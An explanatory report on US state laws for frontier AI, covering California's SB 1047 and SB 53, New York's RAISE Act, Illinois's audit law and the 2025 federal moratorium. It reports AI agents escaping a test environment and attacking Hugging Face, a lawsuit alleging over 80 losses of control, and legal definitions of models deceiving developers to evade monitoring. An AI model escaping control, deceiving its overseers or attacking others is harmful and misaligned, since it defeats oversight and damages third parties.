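It is unclear how much the industry's lobbying influenced the veto. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that he feared losing them. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure in their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to argue that a veto in the industry's home state was a setback for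 the whole world. They promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations and again blamed Congress for its paralysis.

### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state develop guardrails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment at the time.

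The group published its final report in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains the reasoning behind the report's "trust but verify" approach. Policymakers who regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The proposed solution is a first law designed mainly to produce information. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but they must disclose them, and the government gets some power to check. Cuéllar also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, so its favorable view of the approach is not independent.

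Wiener already had a modest bill in the legislature, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. He rewrote SB 53 on July 9, 2025, eight days after the US Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. His office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the new version drew on the working group's recommendations and required the largest companies to disclose their safety practices. This made a second veto much more awkward for Newsom, because he had asked for evidence and chosen the working group that supplied it.

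The bill still lost some provisions before it passed. The July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final version does not. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The Senate gave its final approval by 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

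### What SB 53 requires

The law regulates frontier developers but places its heavier duties only on large ones. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company must update the framework at least once a year where appropriate, and must publish its reasons for any important change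 within 30 days of making it.

The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

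When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a short transparency report. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments in the report and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees responsible for assessing or managing that risk if they report dangers to the authorities.

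A frontier developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
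- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more.

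| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own published framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
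| Incidents to report | Events that raise the risk of critical harm, within 72 hours | Mostly events that have already killed, injured or caused catastrophic damage, within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The second row is the most important. If a company's framework promises round-the-clock monitoring of every model in testing and the company then switches the monitoring off, it violates SB 53. A competitor that never promised monitoring doesn't violate the law by going without it, although its models may be more dangerous. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks also gives them some reason to promise more, because journalists, customers and employees can compare them. Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

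### Federal equivalents and local rules

In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The company was now willing to accept a state law if it could comply through one of these other agreements.

The legislature granted a much smaller version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting, provided it is at least substantially equivalent and aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard need not report to California, but if it breaks that standard, it also violates California law. The state must withdraw the designation if the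 federal standard becomes too weak.

This option covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its framework and transparency reports under state law. The clause does not mention the European code, and a private agreement between a company and an agency does not appear to be a "law, regulation, or guidance document". The office may also choose to designate nothing. SB 53 separately provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without that provision.

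SB 53 overrides local rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these companies have their offices, therefore cannot add its own audit requirement. Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to place a similar limit on the states. Wiener and the other supporters of SB 53 evidently saw some merit in uniform rules set by the state.

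### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation came within six weeks. A watchdog group said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that the state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute showed that when a company writes the standard it must meet, unclear wording can make that standard difficult to enforce.

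SB 53 faced a larger test in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and none of the incidents triggered the law's disclosure rules.

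Advocates had this kind of event in mind when they asked for the law, but the state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which excludes the first three kinds of incident. The fourth comes closest, but it requires both that the model deceive its developer and that catastrophic risk materially increase, and a company can dispute either.

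The main obstacle was the amount of harm required. The fact that the models were still in testing, which press coverage has emphasized, was a smaller obstacle than it seems. A company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model to others, but the incident rules have no such limit, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

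Wiener has said that the state should have kept the original bill, and on this point he is probably right. SB 1047 counted an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. This could happen, for instance, because a model acted autonomously without a user's request or because technical controls failed badly. OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one platform did not raise the risk of a catastrophe, but that would have been hard to argue when hundreds of agents were hacking on their own. It is much less certain that the earlier bill would also have prevented the attack. It required testing and a shutdown capability, but a company can't shut down agents whose escape it has not noticed.

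In August 2026 OpenAI, which two years earlier had told Wiener to leave the subject to Congress, asked California for a stronger law. It proposed that SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and that developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would lower the law's harm threshold and apply it earlier in development. Constantin notes that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to a law it had once opposed. However, OpenAI made the request after a public embarrassment and chose a fairly narrow definition.

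The request came ten days before the legislative session ended. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey from mid-November, lists no amendment to SB 53. The legislature did pass two bills on auditing, and Newsom had signed bills on the subject by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). SB 813 lets the state accredit independent auditors whom developers can hire. An audit is relevant in a later lawsuit over harm but does not settle it. AB 1405 creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, 2026).

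Newsom went further on September 18 with an executive order that told state agencies to speed up the audit laws and to recommend, by November 16, what the state should do about mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and shutdown capability. The recommendations are not binding, and a new California statute normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature vote to make it effective sooner.

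Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws against OpenAI. In September he announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of that month he subpoenaed OpenAI and said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing OpenAI's practices (Holtzclaw, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

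The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state learned that number through an investigation, whereas SB 53 was supposed to bring such information to the government routinely. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws inspired by SB 53. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized annual summaries of reported incidents, and its Department of Technology must advise whether 10^26 operations is still the right threshold.

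## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener had not yet rewritten SB 53, so New York had no California law to copy, and the RAISE Act was closer to the vetoed SB 1047. Two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored it. The Senate passed it 58–1 and the Assembly 119–22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

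### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, required an annual outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The sponsors gave up both provisions before the legislature passed the bill in June. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes the deletions to the governor's later amendments.

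The bill was still stricter than SB 53. A large developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. As under SB 1047, a company could have broken the law while following its own safety plan. Developers also had 72 hours to report any incident that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The New York State Senate's list of such incidents included a model acting without a user's request.

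The bill would have applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such training, regardless of its revenue. It could have covered a startup with billions in investment and hardly any sales. The bill also counted some models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Supporters hoped this would cover the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the $100 million minimum also applied to companies that used distillation, so DeepSeek might still have been exempt.

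### The campaign against the bill

Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The group also texted New Yorkers, urging them to oppose the RAISE Act, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, and the trade association Tech:NYC each held a fundraiser for Governor Kathy Hochul. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000.

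The bill did not formally reach Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). By then Newsom had signed SB 53, so the industry could ask for something easier to grant than a veto. Vetoing a safety bill that passed the Senate 58–1 would be hard to justify, but Hochul could replace its text with California's and still announce a safety law. AI companies and startups urged her to make the bill more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

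On December 9 Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with California's SB 53, almost word for word. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year, and the two sides had until December 19 to agree on the amendments. Legislators took the draft as a final offer and would not accept a copy of California's law. A veto looked likely, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

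How much the industry's money influenced Hochul is unclear. The super PAC Leading the Future began running ads against Bores's congressional campaign in the same week as the rewrite, and Bores took them as a warning to the governor, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. Lapowsky's sources said the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which suggests that Hochul wasn't simply doing what lobbyists told her to.

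Hochul explained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism has some merit, since the bill demanded "appropriate safeguards" without defining them, while SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company must address. But vagueness doesn't explain why the draft cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $1 million. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suggest that SB 53 probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry, and this better explains the lower fines.

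Legislators won some provisions back in the last week. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the deal restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15 days. It also required companies to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and created a state office with broader authority than California's agencies have. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed replacement the following March. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

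### Whether Trump's order changed the deal

President Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws on December 11, during these negotiations. The public radio station WRVO (2025) reported that the order had complicated them.

Hochul's draft went out two days before Trump signed his executive order, so the signed order cannot have caused it. The planned order might have, since Trump had announced it by December 8, when Gounardes and Bores (2025) attacked it in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*. However, adopting SB 53's text would have been an odd way to avoid conflict with the White House, because a leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome state law. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the final version did not mention it. The industry had also been asking for California's text for its own reasons.

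The terms got stronger after December 11, which suggests that Hochul was not afraid of the order. The order may have made her more willing to compromise with legislators, because a veto would have looked like surrender to Trump, but no public evidence shows this.

The order did affect how both sides presented the result. Hochul said New York was acting while the federal government lagged, and Bores said the sponsors had defeated Trump's attempt to stop the bill, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

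### The RAISE Act before and after

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a distilled model costing more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
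| Unsafe models | Release prohibited | No prohibition |
| Incidents to report | Events that show an increased risk of critical harm | The same four kinds as SB 53, mostly after harm has occurred |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
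| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Effective date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The restored 72-hour deadline applies only when a company has reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines that term the same way as SB 53. California officials decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet this definition. If New York interprets the definition the same way, a similar attack in 2027 will not be reportable there either. The June 2025 version of the act would probably have covered such an attack.

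The new office may be more important. It can write regulations, and the law specifically allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power. New York could therefore fix a gap like the one the Hugging Face attack exposed without another bill, although the office could not rewrite a definition in the statute. Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying their major owners at least every two years. They must also pay a share of its costs.

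### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators worked much faster. In May 2026 they revived a dormant bill, SB 315, and replaced its contents. The final House vote came 16 days after the first new amendment was filed. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House 110–0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists eleven Republicans among the bill's sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The federal order, by then almost seven months old, evidently had not deterred either party.

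Most of SB 315's text comes from the California and New York laws, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of those laws has an equivalent requirement. The wording is close to that of an audit provision Gounardes introduced in March 2025 and dropped by June.

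The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

- The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.
- It reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
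- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Suppose a company's framework promises that it will test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests and whether a senior employee was responsible for them. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were any good or whether the model was safe to release, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

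The audit should still help with disputes like the one over whether OpenAI followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders had little to go on except the company's public documents and its denial, while an auditor would have seen the internal documents too. But auditors who want to be hired again next year have a reason to be lenient with their clients, and the ban on other financial ties does not remove that incentive.

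OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. The two laboratories may have considered the audit requirement fairly cheap, since they already publish frameworks and would mostly be paying an auditor to confirm that they follow them.

### How state laws can set a national standard

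Governor Pritzker wanted the Illinois law to influence policy beyond the state. At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the law as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal rules.

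This can work because a frontier model is usually trained once and then sold everywhere. A developer that must follow a published safety framework in California is unlikely to follow a different one for customers in Ohio, and Ohioans can read the framework too. If Illinois requires the company to hire an auditor, the auditor's report is just as useful to a customer in Texas. The strictest state whose market a company cannot give up therefore sets much of the rule for the whole country.

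Lapowsky contrasts this with privacy law, where people whose state has not acted get no rights from another state's statute. Large developers already had most of these duties under SB 53, but the New York and Illinois laws add enforcement. From 2028, a large developer that breaks its own framework could face lawsuits from three attorneys general and a combined maximum of $3 million for a first violation. The two laws would also remain if California's legislature repealed SB 53 or its attorney general lost interest in enforcing it. However, a court ruling that such laws violate the Constitution would probably endanger all three.

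Both sides of the RAISE negotiations talked about a national standard, but they disagreed about its purpose. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, argued that if New York copied California, "we've just created a national standard". City & State pointed out that this would make it harder to pass anything stronger. Bores wanted SB 53 to be a minimum that later states would improve on, and after the signing he said the deal had proved that SB 53 was not a ceiling. The bill had lost its ban on unsafe models, so this was a generous description, but Illinois's audit requirement gave his claim more support seven months later.

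SB 315 can also excuse a developer from the whole act, to the extent that the developer complies with an equivalent federal standard, which must include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. California and New York let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard only for incident reporting. No federal standard that meets Illinois's condition exists yet. If Congress wrote one without overriding state law, companies could switch to it, and Illinois would have the national rule that Pritzker asked for.

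A national standard made this way has a problem with democratic legitimacy. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the US population, and the other four fifths did not elect the legislators who wrote these laws. Supporters can reply that Congress may replace the laws at any time. That is a good legal answer, but it is less satisfying to a Texas voter who disagrees with the rules and whose representatives can't get a bill through Congress.

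### Is it a patchwork?

Critics who complain of a patchwork assume instead that state laws will diverge. A Leading the Future ad said the RAISE Act would help create "a chaotic patchwork". The law firms that advise AI companies disagree about whether this has happened. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described SB 315 as adding to an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identified a common regulatory model. The three laws are similar enough to compare duty by duty.

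| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Ten subjects | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Same | Same |
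| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

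None of these laws requires something that another forbids. A company can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. It writes one detailed framework, hires one auditor and reports every incident within 72 hours. If it learns on a Monday morning that thieves have stolen a model's weights and injured someone, it has until Thursday morning to tell New York and Illinois. California's deadline is 12 days later, so the company can send California the same facts at the same time.

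The extra work is mainly the audit, two ownership filings and sending reports to several offices, which is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz's warning about the cost to startups mostly doesn't apply here, because few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those that do, but have less than $500 million in revenue, must publish a short report with each model and report serious incidents. They do not need a framework or an audit.

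The frontier laws do not require developers to get a state's approval for a model, although Trump complained when he signed the executive order that American companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states. The closest requirement is in New York and Illinois, which forbid a large developer to operate without a current statement of the company's ownership, but filing one does not involve a state judgment on its technology.

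The patchwork complaint is much more plausible for state AI laws in general than for the frontier laws. Will Scharf, a Trump adviser, counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in December 2025, and laws on hiring, health care and chatbots for children can differ in ways that force companies to change their products. Those differences are a poor reason to override the frontier laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that the feared flood of conflicting rules had largely not arrived, at least for frontier models, and the Illinois law does little to change that.

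The three laws could still diverge. Three attorneys general may read the same definition differently, and New York's office can add rules that the other states lack. Each new law has also added duties to those in the last one, so a company might reasonably worry more about what later states will add than about the present burden. For now, though, the added duties don't contradict each other. A company that objects to them is objecting to their strictness, and a strict federal law would not resolve that objection.

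So far only states with Democratic governors have enacted frontier laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer found transparency bills resembling SB 53 in Michigan and in Utah, where Republicans control both the legislature and the governor's office. Neither state had enacted its bill by July, when Illinois became the third state with a frontier law. A close copy of an existing law would add little work for developers, but a law that defined catastrophic risk in its own way, or required a test that no other state recognized, would strengthen the complaint that state laws form a patchwork.

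## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and the 99–1 Senate vote

### From a think tank to the House budget bill

In May 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed that Congress limit new AI rules from both federal agencies and the states during a "learning period." In the institute's paper, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, Adam Thierer named Colorado's AI Act and SB 1047 as examples of the kind of state regulation he wanted to limit. One model for the moratorium was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which kept states from taxing internet access or singling out online commerce for special taxes.

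Companies made requests in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares the submissions. OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z all wanted federal law to override state AI laws, though a16z asked for this only for rules on model development. OpenAI and Google also wanted a national framework. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. None of them had asked in writing for a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws with nothing to replace them.

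It is unclear who turned these requests into such a ban. A political consultant told Obsolete that tech companies had coordinated the effort, hoping to make legislators in other states hesitate. A tech lobbyist called the provision a "fluke" from a16z, which the lobbyist said was less experienced than the big companies and simply asked for everything it wanted. Both sources were anonymous and on the opposing side. Either way, the big companies soon joined in, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* described the ban as a top priority for both Meta and a16z.

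Thierer took the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on April 3, 2025, in a submission titled *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. A month later Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives at a hearing whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wasn't sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the others agreed.

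Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee, published the text on May 11, a few days after that hearing. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The committee approved the provision on May 14, after Democrats failed to remove it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended it there but insisted that Congress had to write its own rules and that "no one wants this to go on for ten years". In February he had told a conference that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing", but the provision blocked state laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

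Before the floor vote, House leaders changed the ban to cover laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce and to exempt laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the budget bill containing the ban 215–214 on May 22.

That vote is weak evidence of how much support the moratorium had, because the bill also contained most of President Trump's domestic agenda. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and admitted on June 3 that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. She said she would have voted no had she known, which would have been enough to defeat the bill, and threatened to vote no if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium intact.

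### The Byrd rule and the broadband condition

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Lawmakers could use it to pass unrelated policies, so the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that don't affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reviews each disputed provision.

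The House moratorium looked easy to challenge because a ban on enforcing state laws costs the Treasury nothing. House Republicans had put it in a section that funded the Commerce Department's purchases of commercial AI, apparently to argue that state laws would slow those purchases. Hendrix reports that an analyst predicted critics would find the connection contrived.

The text Cruz released on June 5 instead tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet service to places that lack it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) interpreted the new text as a condition on funding. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, interpreted it as an outright ban that applied whether or not a state wanted broadband money, which would mean Cruz had not solved the Byrd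 problem.

Cruz then renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new funding for states that accepted it. The parliamentarian approved this approach on the weekend of June 21. Under the Byrd rule, a provision can survive if it is a necessary "term or condition" of federal spending, and a promise not to enforce AI laws in return for a grant arguably qualifies. Axios (2025) reported that the Congressional Budget Office now found a small budgetary effect in parts of the section, and that an extra $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts had helped.

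The ruling surprised people on both sides. Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn had predicted that the moratorium would be removed. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against it for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, said he had "never seen that before" in two decades on Capitol Hill. The parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26 and advised Cruz to rewrite the text. She approved the revised version the next day.

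In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) identified a further problem that she had apparently not considered. Under the text, no participating state "may enforce" a law regulating AI, and the penalty was not limited to a loss of money. Courts had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue. If a state took the grant and later tried to fine an AI company, the company could probably have asked a judge to throw out the case. Arnold and Bullock argued that giving rights to companies outside the grant agreement is not a condition of a grant. Those rights would also have made the "optional" program much closer to real preemption in any state that joined.

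### How much money a state would have risked

Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake and that states were free to refuse it. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the text endangered all $42.45 billion. Who was right depended on whether the original BEAD money counted as already "obligated," meaning legally committed to a recipient. The Commerce Department had obligated it to the states, but the states had not yet obligated it to the internet providers that would do the work.

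In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that this second step triggered the condition, so a state could not pay its providers until it had certified that it would not enforce AI laws, even if it had never asked for new money. The memo's example is Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and laws requiring businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, Utah would have had to choose between the money and enforcing those laws.

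Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, took a position between the two. They agreed with Cruz that the main condition applied only to money made available after the bill became law. But another clause let the department withdraw "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, without specifying which funds. A state that accepted even a small part of the new money and later enforced an AI law could therefore lose its whole broadband grant. Refusing the new money reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, because the department could withdraw an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and attach the AI condition when it awarded the money again.

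The revision of June 27 removed most of the danger for states that refused. The table applies each reading to Utah.

| Reading | If Utah refused the new money | If Utah took it and then enforced an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz | No loss | Loses the new money |
| Cantwell | $317 million frozen unless it gives up its AI laws | Could lose the $317 million and the new money |
| Bullock and Arnold | Probably no loss, unless the department withdrew the old grant for another reason | Could lose the $317 million and the new money |
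| Revised text of June 27, according to Obsolete | No loss | Could lose the $317 million and the new money |

Bullock and Arnold's reading fits the earlier text best because it explains why the drafters limited one clause, but not the other, to new money. Even the revised version was a bad bargain. Congress had not settled how to divide the $500 million, but if Utah had received the same share as in the original program, the state would have gained about $3.7 million and put $317 million at risk. Obsolete noted that the fact sheet from Cruz's committee did not mention this.

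A governor might still have taken the money, either without noticing the risk or because the state had no AI laws it wanted to enforce. The offer was most tempting to poor and rural states. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent. The Senate version would therefore have put the least pressure on states like New York, whose legislature had just passed the RAISE Act. Because it might have kept Montana from regulating AI while leaving the frontier bills in place, the House version was much better for frontier developers.

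Administration officials didn't always describe the program as optional. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run it, wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", according to the Center for American Progress.

### The case for a pause

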